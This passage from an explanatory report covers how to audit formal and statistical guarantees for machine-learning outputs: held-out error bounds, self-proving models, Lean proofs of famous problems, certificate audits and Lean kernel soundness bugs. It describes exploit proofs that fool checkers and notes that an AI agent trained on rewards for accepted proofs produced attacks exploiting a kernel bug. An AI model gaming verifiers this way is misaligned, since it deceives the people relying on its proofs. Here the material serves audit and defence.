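None of this invalidates the 2025 method, whose proof uses a stopped process. Once someone has proved the right theorem, a recipient can check the inequalities without thinking about the process. The distinction matters most to the person proving that theorem in a proof assistant, because the function doesn't determine the stopping rule, the dynamics or what is known at each moment. The formal statement has to supply them, and Neustroev leaves open how best to do this. Published guarantees in this field have failed before. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan whose title states that one family of almost-sure safety guarantees does "not hold".

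These methods need a mathematical model of the system, so they cannot be used when only recordings of past runs are available. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) trains a certificate on recorded runs and bounds the probability that it fails on a new run. The bound assumes that the runs' starting states are independent random samples, and it holds only with high confidence.

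### What a held-out test can prove

The simplest guarantee of this kind is an upper bound on a classifier's *true error* $p$, the probability that it gets a random example from some population wrong. The classifier is fixed before $n$ independent examples are drawn from that population. Let $X_i$ be 1 if it gets the $i$-th example wrong and 0 otherwise. The measured error $\hat{p}$ is the average of the $X_i$, and it can underestimate $p$ by chance.

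The argument that gave the 5% limit also works for this risk. For any $s > 0$, define

$$M_k = \exp\Bigl(s\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p - X_i) - \frac{k s^2}{8}\Bigr), \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

Each $p - X_i$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. By a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma, the average of $e^{s(p - X_i)}$ is then at most $e^{s^2/8}$. So $M_k$ never rises in expectation, and the chance that it reaches 100 is at most 1%. If $M_n$ is below 100, taking logarithms and dividing by $sn$ gives

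$$p - \hat{p} < \frac{\ln 100}{sn} + \frac{s}{8}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $s = \sqrt{8 \ln 100 / n}$, where it equals

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2n}} \approx 0.0152 \quad\text{for } n = 10{,}000.$$

With a test set of 10,000 examples, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most about 1.5 percentage points, with 99% confidence. A classifier that gets 300 of the examples wrong has a measured error of 3%, so its true error is at most about 4.5%. The 99% confidence means that at most one in a hundred test sets drawn the same way would give a limit that is too low.

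The classifier has to be fixed before anyone draws the test set. If a developer tries 1,000 classifiers on the same examples and keeps the best, each one has a chance of scoring well by luck. Allowing for all 1,000 raises the margin from 1.5 to 2.4 points.

### Putting the inference in a proof assistant

In *Certifying the True Error*, Bagnall and Stewart (2019) proved bounds like these in Rocq. Their system, MLCERT, imports networks trained in TensorFlow. They tested it on two small networks for recognizing handwritten digits, each with ten hidden units, using 240,000 training examples and 40,000 test examples. The guarantees in the table have a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹.

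| Network | Training accuracy | Guaranteed from training data | Test accuracy | Guaranteed from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit weights | 92.5% | 77% | 92.6% | 91% |
| 16-bit weights | 95.8% | 53% | 95.7% | 94% |

Training uses the training data to choose the network, so a guarantee from that data has to account for every network that training could have produced. With 2-bit weights, there are $2^{15{,}944}$ possible networks. The 16-bit format allows far more, so the 16-bit network has a weaker guarantee even though it is more accurate. A guarantee from the test data doesn't have to account for the other possible networks, so both networks lose only 1.6 points.

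The Rocq proof assistant checked the probability argument and the count of possible networks. Bagnall and Stewart assumed two textbook inequalities as axioms and measured the accuracy with unverified programs. The claim of "at least 91% accurate" therefore depends on both a theorem and a measurement made outside Rocq.

*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2021) uses Lean to prove a bound for classifiers that compare one number with a threshold. Three standard textbooks either prove a closely related result incorrectly or leave out the hardest step. Two of them choose an interval with probability exactly $\epsilon$, which may not exist. For example, if the data is a fair coin toss that gives 0 or 1, no interval has probability 0.25.

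The paper's statement of the theorem seems to be off by one. For an error of at most 0.5 with 75% confidence, the printed formula gives a sample size of one, but the paper's informal proof correctly gives two. The Lean version may count examples differently, so a recipient should read the formal statement rather than the prose.

*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) formalizes a more general bound, which depends on how well a class of classifiers can fit random noise rather than on how many classifiers it contains. The bound can therefore also apply to infinite classes.

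Two recent approaches try to get useful numbers for larger models:

- Elmecker-Plakolm (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, uses formal verification to bound *stability*, which is roughly how little a trained model depends on any single training example. The resulting guarantees are orders of magnitude tighter than those of other sound computational methods. The largest tests trained only a classification layer on top of a language model.
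- *Bound to Disagree* (2026) bounds a model's error through a second model that is easier to analyse. Whenever the first model is wrong, either the second is wrong too or the two disagree. If the second has an error of at most 6% and they disagree on at most 3% of inputs, the first has an error of at most 9%. Measuring disagreement doesn't require labelled data.

Some "certificates of generalization" give weaker guarantees. The certificate in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proves that a developer computed a certain score correctly, but the evidence linking that score to the true error is experimental.

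### The samples are outside the proof

A theorem about held-out error has the form "if the examples are independent draws from the population, then the error bound holds with the stated confidence". The proof assistant checks that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but it can't check how the data were collected.

Suppose the 10,000 test images are 100 photographs, each copied 100 times. The measured error then depends on only 100 independent draws, so the margin should be 15 points instead of 1.5. The proof would still pass with $n = 10{,}000$ because it assumes the samples are independent. Tampering with the data can also violate this assumption. If the population changes after the test, the theorem is still true, but it describes the old population.

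### A materials model with a Lean proof

*Proof-Carrying Materials* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) combines statistics and Lean in a way that makes it easy to misjudge what has a proof. The paper studies networks that predict a material's energy and the forces on its atoms, using density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation based on quantum mechanics, as the reference. Automated searches look for materials on which one network, CHGNet, fails. The results determine an "envelope", a set of limits on properties such as atomic mass within which CHGNet is supposed to be reliable. A program then writes Lean files about the envelope.

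| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| If CHGNet is accurate enough throughout the envelope, it is accurate enough for each material in it | Lean proof |
| The envelope isn't empty | Lean proof |
| If DFT is within 0.1 eV per atom of reality, and CHGNet within $e$ of DFT, then CHGNet is within $0.1 + e$ of reality | Lean proof |
| CHGNet is accurate enough throughout the envelope | Axiom |
| DFT is within 0.1 eV per atom of reality | Assumption |
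| The position of the envelope's limits | Estimate from test results |
| A separate model can predict which materials CHGNet fails on | Measurement on 10,000 materials kept aside |

The main safety theorem applies the axiom and adds nothing to it, so everything a buyer of the certificate would want to know is assumed, not proved. Basu and Chakraborty openly call the axiom the theorem's only unverified assumption and write that the proofs "verify reasoning correctness, not physics".

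The paper's own data suggests that the axiom is false. CHGNet failed on 93.2% of the benchmark materials. The envelope contained 97 materials, with a reported precision of 7.2%. If precision means the share of those materials on which CHGNet is reliable, as the failure rate suggests, it was reliable on 7 of the 97. The limits in the Lean file differ somewhat from those in the text, so the 97 materials may belong to another version of the envelope. Even so, one failure inside the envelope would refute the axiom, and Lean has no access to the test results.

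The proof that the envelope isn't empty also doesn't show that it contains a real material. Its example has 2.71 chemical elements, which satisfies the numerical limits, but a real material has a whole number of elements.

The measurements are more useful than the proofs. Given one material on which CHGNet fails and one on which it doesn't, the risk model rates the failure as riskier about 94% of the time. In a simulation, a search for thermoelectric materials that used the risk model to choose 130 materials for DFT calculations found 306 stable materials, compared with 244 for CHGNet alone. The same setup with 130 randomly chosen materials found 296, so most of the gain came from the extra calculations and adding a second network.

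A statistical specification would suit this problem better. Someone could fix the envelope, draw 459 new materials from it at random, and run DFT on each. If CHGNet passed every time, its failure rate in the envelope would be below 1% with 99% confidence, because a higher rate would produce 459 passes in a row less than 1% of the time. That inference could be proved in Lean. The guarantee would still depend on assumptions about how the materials were chosen and how accurate DFT is. The present envelope would almost certainly fail the test within the first few materials.

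## Language models that return answers with proofs

A held-out test can show that a model gets at most 4.5% of questions wrong, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes *self-proving models*, which are language models trained to prove to a fixed program that each answer is correct. The program is the checker, and the model is an untrusted producer. Research on interactive proofs calls the checker a verifier. People write it by hand and prove it sound, and users run it on every answer.

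### A greatest common divisor with evidence

Amit and colleagues' test case is the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others. Given 212 and 159, the model should return 53 and two integers called *Bézout coefficients*, here 1 and −1. The checker confirms three facts:

$$1\cdot 212 + (-1)\cdot 159 = 53, \qquad 212 = 4\cdot 53, \qquad 159 = 3\cdot 53.$$

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides the left-hand side of the first equation, so it divides 53 and cannot be larger than 53. The other two equations show that 53 is itself a common divisor.

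Without the divisibility checks, the wrong answer 106 could pass with the coefficients 2 and −2, even though it doesn't divide 159. The first equation is also needed because the answer 1 passes both divisibility checks. No choice of coefficients satisfies the equation for 1, since every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

The printed rule doesn't require the answer to be positive. Without that condition, the checker would also accept −53, because the coefficients −1 and 1 give −53 and it divides both numbers. The inputs in the paper run from 1 to 10,000, and Amit and colleagues probably take a positive answer for granted, but anyone who implements the rule has to add the condition.

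Checking takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions, but finding the coefficients can take more work. For 46 and 39, whose GCD is 1, Euclid's algorithm takes several rounds to produce −11 and 13, while the checker only has to confirm that −506 + 507 = 1 and that 1 divides both numbers.

### How often the model convinces the checker

Soundness is a property of the checker. For every input and every wrong answer, the checker accepts with probability at most $s$, whatever program it interacts with. The general definition allows several rounds of random questions, so $s$ can be above zero, but it is zero for the GCD checker.

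A model's *verifiability* is the probability that it convinces the checker on an input drawn from a given distribution. A model with verifiability $\beta$ answers correctly on at least a fraction $\beta - s$ of those inputs, where $s$ is the checker's soundness error. Verifiability may fall sharply on unfamiliar inputs, but soundness stays the same, so the user gets more rejections, and the probability of accepting a wrong answer is still at most $s$.

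Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch and tested it on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| Training | Correct GCD | Correct GCD with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Answers with coefficients | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards from the checker | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, the first steps of Euclid's algorithm, then coefficients | 98.6% | 96.0% |

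(The paper's text gives 79.3% for the third row.) The model in the second row found the right GCD for 98.8% of pairs but could prove it for only 60.3%. For 38.5% of pairs, the checker rejected a correct answer because the coefficients were wrong. The model in the first row is the most accurate, but it gets two answers in a thousand wrong, and its user can't tell which ones.

Training the model by rewarding it whenever the checker accepted its proof required no worked examples, but took more than a month. Training on examples that included steps of Euclid's algorithm took about 75 minutes per run. However many steps the examples showed, the models proved answers for a larger share of number pairs than the algorithm can finish in that many steps, so they did more than copy the steps.

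A few lines of ordinary code compute GCDs perfectly, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn to supply proofs. The method also needs a separate model for each kind of question.

Rewards from a checker have since become a standard way to train large language models, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. This raises average accuracy, but a user gets a guarantee about an answer only by running a sound checker on it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) instead trains the checker along with the model. This could help with tasks for which nobody can write a checker by hand, but the checker's reliability then depends on the training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a person as the checker and allows for their mistakes.

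### The Riemann hypothesis

By late 2026, language models were producing Lean proofs of famous open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed.

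Alpöge's note was four pages long, and the proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.

| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the definition, which was already in Mathlib |
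| Does the library compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the library prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's statement |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the export |

Only the first question required people to read mathematics, and they could read a short definition and the definitions it relies on instead of 17 million lines. The statement was already in Mathlib, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed it to fit the proof.

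*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies, since an altered file could have changed what the theorem means. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a machine with no network connection rebuilt the 61.5-billion-byte exported proof exactly.

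Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, but the verdicts came from proof checkers that other people also ran, so Claude wasn't judging its own work. A bug in Lean's kernel would be more serious, and the kernel has had at least one that affected soundness. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, kernels written in different programming languages are unlikely to share a bug. The communities' statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full, adds that two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an exported file that contains no runnable code, so a malicious program hidden in the library couldn't have interfered with them.

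The result is as certain as such work gets, but it doesn't yet explain why the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understands the proof yet. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admitted releasing a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it.

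### What the code proves and what the paper claims

OpenAI's October release was harder to assess because it covered hundreds of results at once. It contained 722 papers on 372 open problems, and about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that AI-generated code needs some tests before it can be trusted, and that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically on this release.

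One of those tests is to read what the code proves. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the post, Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims a full proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. That corollary is an achievement in its own right, and Lean's kernel can confirm it. But someone who reads only the abstract and sees that Lean accepted the code would believe that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

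Code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the code states the theorem correctly, Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true, but not that the paper's argument is valid. Anyone who wants to reuse a step from that argument has to check it separately.

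Sometimes the dispute is about whether a theorem answers the original question. OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists, and its Lean code is now public. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, objects that the official problem requires more than this weak kind of existence. It says the proof must also establish further properties, such as a mass gap, and that OpenAI's doesn't. People have to settle this by comparing the formal theorem with the official description of the problem.

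This kind of reading takes longer when the papers are obscure. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who found the October paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that it would have gone "straight into the bin" at a journal. New research theorems also often have no existing statement in Mathlib, so someone has to read a new formal statement, and any definitions written for it, before the proof is of much use. This is still far less work than checking the proof, but it has to be done for each result.

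### Ordinary answers and the boundary around the model

Most questions people ask language models, such as requests for medical advice, have no formal statement to prove. In a preprint from the company Ascendr, Koomullil instead certifies calculations made from the model's output. A *trust boundary* separates the language model and similar components from Lean. Once a component has turned text into structured data, such as a list of labeled claims, Lean can prove facts about the data.

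Koomullil distinguishes *computational verification*, which shows that an output meets a stated specification given the pipeline's inputs, from *semantic verification*, which would show that an answer is true of the world. The certificates provide only computational verification.

Suppose a clinical tool splits its recommendation into 20 equally important claims. The retrieved documents support 19 of them, but a drug label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the safe range. A score that counts only support would be 95%. Koomullil's system also tracks evidence against each claim, so a claim can be supported, contradicted, both or neither. Here 5% of the claims are contradicted, so if the limit is 2%, a theorem guarantees that the system blocks the answer.

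But another model labels which documents contradict which claims. If it mislabels the kidney claim as supported, the contradicted share is 0% and the system releases the dangerous answer with a valid certificate. The theorem is about the labels, and the paper explicitly assumes that they are accurate, that the system has split the answer into claims correctly, and that certain rewordings preserve the answer's meaning. Koomullil also acknowledges that the method can't catch a false claim if the model repeats it consistently and a corrupted document supports it.

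Instead of blocking the whole answer, the system can drop the claims that fail and keep the most valuable set that can still be certified. A separate theorem deals with small changes that pass through several stages. If stage $i$ tolerates a change of up to $m_i$ and multiplies any change by at most $g_i$, the whole pipeline tolerates

$$B = \min_i \frac{m_i}{\prod_{j<i} g_j}.$$

For example, if the first stage tolerates 0.10 and multiplies changes by up to 5, and the second tolerates 0.30, the limit is the smaller of 0.10 and 0.30/5, which is 0.06. Lean has checked the proof for two stages. The version for any number of stages is written but not yet compiled.

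### What the pilots found

Koomullil tested the contradiction check by adding contradictions to HotpotQA, a public set of questions that come with both relevant and distracting passages. The check caught every added contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of harmless answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of harmless answers to catch them all. This is promising, but Koomullil revised the hypotheses several times before one passed, and contradictions planted for a test may be easier to spot than those that arise naturally.

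Another pair of pilots examined *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that search systems use to represent text. A good embedding should move little when someone rewords a question and more when the meaning changes. The certificate records both movements, and its central condition is roughly that the change of meaning produces the larger one. The condition held for only 20 to 30% of short, deliberately difficult queries, compared with 98 to 100% of long passages. The proofs are equally valid in both settings, but for most of the short queries the certificate records that the embedding failed the condition, so it gives no reason to rely on the search results.

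The remaining pilot tested an agent that could change files in a sandbox. The agent proposed actions, and Lean checked each one against written conditions before a small program carried it out. Koomullil injected the unsafe actions directly, which departed from the registered design.

| Protection | Unsafe actions blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A list of forbidden patterns | 28% |
| Conditions checked in Lean | 67% |

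The Lean version blocked no legitimate deletions or similar actions, but it fell well short of its 95% target. A third of the unsafe actions satisfied every written condition, so the specification was at fault, not the proofs. Koomullil points out that the log shows which conditions need extending. The log helps with the attacks in the test, but it doesn't show how many other gaps remain.

### Proofs that an output follows the rules

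Some decisions, such as how much tax someone owes, have written rules that can be made exact. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes *proof-carrying output* for these cases. A named authority publishes a predicate $\varphi$ that a computer can evaluate. Given signed documents $x$, an AI system must return both an answer $y$ and a machine-checkable proof that $\varphi(x, y) = 1$. An independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer.

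The proposal also creates a record for later disputes. Before acting, the user adds a cryptographic commitment to a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The commitment binds the user to the question, the rules, the answer, the proof, the time and the version of the validating program. The user reveals the proof only if there is an audit. A company therefore can't later substitute a better proof or claim that it used different rules. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations.

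The proofs do not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs or the correctness of the rules. A proof can show that a tax bill follows from the declared income, but if that income is false or the authority wrote a tax bracket incorrectly, the proof will still pass even though the bill is wrong.

In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) replaces the proof assistant with cryptography. The method turns a rule into arithmetic, where 0 means true and any positive number means false. An equation $a = b$ becomes $(a-b)^2$. "And" becomes addition, because non-negative numbers add up to 0 only if each one is 0, and "or" becomes multiplication. If an agent pays 120 euros for three items at 40 euros each, the rule "total = price × quantity" gives $(120 - 120)^2 = 0$. If it pays 130 euros, the result is 100, so the payment breaks the rule. Without the squares,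 an overpayment of 10 euros on one invoice and an underpayment of 10 euros on another would cancel out.

Calculations with several steps need a record of those steps. Gabbay's example is a proof that $2^2 = 4$, in which each column builds on an earlier one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Result | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Builds on column | 1 (unused) | 1 | 2 |

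The constraints check that each result is either 1 (the starting value) or the base times the result in the column it builds on. If someone submits only the last column, its claim is still true, but the check fails because the column refers to column 2, which is missing.

A cryptographic proof system can then produce a short proof that all the constraints hold. The recipient can check this proof without repeating the calculation and, in some versions, without seeing the private data behind it. A bank could use this to show that it followed a policy without publishing its customers' accounts. Unlike a Lean proof, this kind of proof depends on cryptographic assumptions and allows a small chance of error. Gabbay outlines the approach but leaves questions of specification, auditing and deployment to a full implementation. As with Avni and colleagues' proofs, a certificate doesn't show that the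 specification is correct.

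## What a recipient may rely on, and how to audit it

A bundle guarantees that its result satisfies its specification for the given model and inputs, provided that the proof assistant's kernel is sound, the axioms behind the proof are acceptable and the stated assumptions hold. The bundle in the earlier margin example contains the number 0.3 and guarantees, under the same conditions, that the first score, $2x$, exceeds the second, $x + 0.4$, by at least 0.3 for every $x$ from 0.9 to 1.1.

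None of the following conclusions can be drawn from that bundle:

- The producer is correct on other problems. A program that returned 0.3 for every problem would also have passed here.
- The first class wins for other inputs. At $x = 0.3$ the scores are 0.6 and 0.7, so the second class wins.
- A retrained model still qualifies. If retraining changed the second score to $x + 1$, the second class would win at $x = 0.9$, by 1.9 to 1.8.
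- The first class is the right answer. The specification compares two formulas and doesn't mention what the input depicts.
- The deployed program computes these two formulas. It might scale $x$ first, or round.

### The audit, step by step

A recipient can check most of the conditions in six steps:

1. Read the theorem's statement and every definition it uses.
2. Confirm that the model in the statement is the model in use, for example by comparing hashes.
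3. List the axioms that the proof depends on.
4. Look in that list for unfinished proofs and for results of compiled evaluation.
5. Recheck the proof with a kernel that other people wrote.
6. Compare the assumptions with the conditions in which the system will run.

Reading comes first because steps 3 to 5 can't detect a wrong statement. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, gives a two-line example. The first line redefines "+" on natural numbers as multiplication. The second proves the theorem $1 + 0 = 0$, which the kernel correctly accepts because the statement now means $1 \times 0 = 0$. The file compiles, Lean's rechecking tool accepts it, and the axiom list looks normal. Even when the recipient displays the theorem, Lean prints $1 + 0 = 0$ with no sign that "+" has changed.

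A bundle about a neural network has many more places for such a change, including the definitions of the network, the margin and the comparison sign. A recipient can avoid checking most of these places by writing the statement in a separate file that imports only trusted libraries and having a tool confirm that the bundle proves exactly that statement. Lean (2026) recommends a tool called comparator for this when the proof may be dishonest.

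### Reading the axiom list

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those hidden in helper lemmas. Most proofs that use Lean's mathematical library depend on some or all of three standard ones:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection known to have one.
- `Quot.sound`: when one groups things by a relation, related things end up in the same group.

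An unfinished proof appears as `sorryAx`, the axiom behind Lean's placeholder, `sorry`. Compiled evaluation adds an entry too.

In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), compiled evaluation leads to a false proof. Lean has a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the function's definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The axiom list gives the trick away:

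```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
 flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
```

The fourth entry comes from the compiled evaluation. Older versions of Lean called it `Lean.ofReduceBool`, so an audit script that searches for the old name would miss the new one. A script should instead keep a list of permitted axioms and reject all others. If the recipient has decided to trust the compiler for a particular computation, the recipient can add that entry to the list.

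Some assumptions never appear in the axiom list. Suppose a theorem states that if a car's position sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres, the car stays on the road. The sensor's accuracy is a condition in the statement, so it adds nothing to the axiom list, even if nobody has tested the sensor. An author could instead declare the accuracy as an axiom, as Basu and Chakraborty did with the accuracy of CHGNet, which would put it in the list. The sixth step therefore has to cover conditions in the statement, non-standard axioms, and facts that nobody expressed in Lean, such as which file the deployed program loads.

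### Auditing a patent certificate

*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a system that makes a good test case because the record it returns looks more impressive than it is. A patent claim consists of requirements, and a product infringes only if it meets all of them. Language models and text-similarity measures score how well a product's documents match each requirement, from 0 to 1. Lean then computes a weighted average of these scores, called *coverage*. A requirement counts as zero if a requirement it depends on falls below a threshold.

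Suppose a claim has three requirements with weights 1, 1 and 3 and scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The third depends on the second, and the threshold is 0.5. The second requirement is below the threshold, so the third counts as zero, and the coverage is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 0.9 + 1 \cdot 0.4 + 3 \cdot 0}{5} \times 100 = 26\%.$$

The record that Lean returns has five proof fields.

| Field | What it proves | What a recipient learns |
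|---|---|---|
| `p_acyclic` | No requirement depends on itself, directly or through others | The dependency rule can be applied in a definite order |
| `p_lattice` | If $a \le b$ and $b \le c$, then $a \le c$ | Nothing about the patent |
| `p_propag` | A requirement counts as zero if one it depends on is below the threshold | The calculation follows the dependency rule |
| `p_bounded` | The coverage is between 0 and 100 | The percentage isn't impossible |
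| `p_deps` | The recorded coverage equals the formula's value for these scores and this threshold | The number belongs to these inputs |

The first step of the audit shows that some proofs differ from what their names suggest. In the compiled version, `p_lattice` proves only one of the several laws of a complete lattice, whereas in the paper's general schema it stands for a proof that match scores form a complete lattice. `p_deps` is an equation that holds by definition, not a statement about dependencies, but without it someone could put any number in the coverage field.

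For the second step, the recipient has to compare the requirements, weights and dependencies in Lean with the actual patent. The five fields don't refer to the product's documents, so the record doesn't show which product the scores describe. Koomullil's case study uses an invented claim about a memory module.

A function's axiom list does not cover the proofs that callers pass to it. The function that builds the record, `generateCertificate`, requires the caller to supply a proof that the scores are valid. `#print axioms generateCertificate` correctly lists only the three standard axioms, because the function itself depends on no others. But a caller can supply `sorry` in place of the validity proof, and the function will still return a record that the kernel accepts.

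Suppose a formatting error turns the score 0.9 into 9, and the second score is now 0.6, so that all three requirements count. The coverage is then $(9 + 0.6 + 2.4)/5 = 240\%$. A caller who used `sorry` would receive a record whose `p_bounded` field holds a supposed proof that this number is at most 100. Someone who audited only the function would miss the problem, but the axiom list of the returned record contains `sorryAx`, so Koomullil's rule, which permits only the three standard axioms, rejects the record.

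A record can pass all of these steps and still mislead. If the second score in the first example rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, all still valid, and the coverage is 78%. Using a different language model could easily cause such a change, and Lean would certify either result, 26% or 78%. Koomullil states that the scores are unverified inputs and warns that if the system misses a relevant document, it can issue a valid certificate of non-infringement that is legally misleading. A lawyer can rely on the record for the arithmetic but has to defend the scores in some other way.

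### How far to trust the kernel

Koomullil gives several reasons to trust Lean's kernel, including that it has only about 5,000 lines of code and that the Lean4Lean project has verified it. The second reason is overstated. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) presents a second kernel, written in Lean, and proves parts of that second kernel correct. The official kernel is a separate program written in C++.

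Lean4Lean is fast enough for everyday use. It took 58.8 minutes to check Mathlib and the libraries it depends on, compared with 44.5 minutes for the official kernel. Carneiro deliberately left out support for compiled evaluation, which he calls "unsound by design".

Its proof covers the main functions that check an expression against definitions already accepted. It doesn't yet cover the code that adds new definitions, or anything to do with *inductive types*, Lean's mechanism for defining new kinds of data.

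Trying to prove these functions correct exposed a bug in Lean. With each expression, Lean stores a small number that indicates whether the expression contains variables. An expression nested about 16.8 million levels deep overflowed the space for this number. Lean printed an error message but continued with the value 0, which means "no variables". Two expressions with different variables could then count as equal, which led to a contradiction. Carneiro found the bug because a lemma about this code couldn't be proved. Lean now stops when the overflow occurs.

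More kernel bugs were found in the summer of 2026, several with the help of AI. On 25 July, a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, appeared in a public repository. The kernel accepted it, and its axiom list was empty. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same flaw to prove $0 = 1$, also without axioms. So an empty axiom list does not protect against a bug in the kernel. The table lists this bug and four others from Lean's July and August release notes.

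| Fix announced | What was wrong | Would other checks have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | The kernel accepted certain definitions with stray variables | Yes. The attack has to run in the same process as the kernel, and comparator prevents this |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped a check on some inductive types (the Collatz bug) | Not comparator alone. The separate checker nanoda didn't have this bug |
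| 21 August | The kernel sometimes failed to recognise that a type was a statement | Not nanoda, which accepted the false proof too. Lean's developers believe Lean4Lean is unaffected |
| 21 August | The answer to "are these equal?" could depend on earlier questions | Yes. nanoda rejected both known attacks |
| 21 August | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Yes, with a checker such as nanoda that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

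The Collatz file nevertheless passed a week-old version of nanoda. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, which quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, the file exploited a second, unrelated bug in that version. An attacker can look for a different bug in each checker and exploit them all in one file.

The table also shows why no single extra checker is enough. Lean4Lean probably avoids the third bug, but it runs on Lean's runtime, so the fifth could have affected it. nanoda was probably exposed to the third bug but not the fifth. Someone who expects attacks should use the latest versions of both. Brossard also advises rechecking old proofs after each fix.

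An honest author is very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs. Lean's normal interface catches the faulty definition in the Collatz file, so the file's author had to bypass that interface and send the definition straight to the kernel. The risk is greater with proofs from AI systems, because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof also rewards proofs that exploit a bug. An OpenAI agent produced both known attacks on the fourth bug in the table, and de Moura expects more such attacks.

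Recipients can choose from many checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, tests 36 entries on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof, so a report that an independent checker accepted a proof is weak evidence unless it names the checker. The checker nanoda accepted none of the invalid proofs and checks Mathlib in 16 minutes of processor time, compared with 34 for the official kernel. The fastest entry takes about one minute.

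According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, Lean4Lean also rejected every invalid proof, but it wrongly rejected seven valid ones, so a rejection by Lean4Lean alone is a reason to investigate, not proof of a fault. The Arena describes Lean4Lean as not really independent, because Carneiro derived it from the official kernel.

Even very large proofs can go through several checkers. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta* reports that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Lean4Lean accepted every module. The two checkers with their own soundness proofs, which Mint names as con-leche and con-ron, decline a few of the Arena's tests, so a recipient may need another checker for some proofs.

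### When a bundle leaves the proof assistant

A bundle's type protects a result only inside Lean. Once the result leaves, what the recipient should do depends on what the sender provides.

| What arrives | What it gives the recipient | What to do with it |
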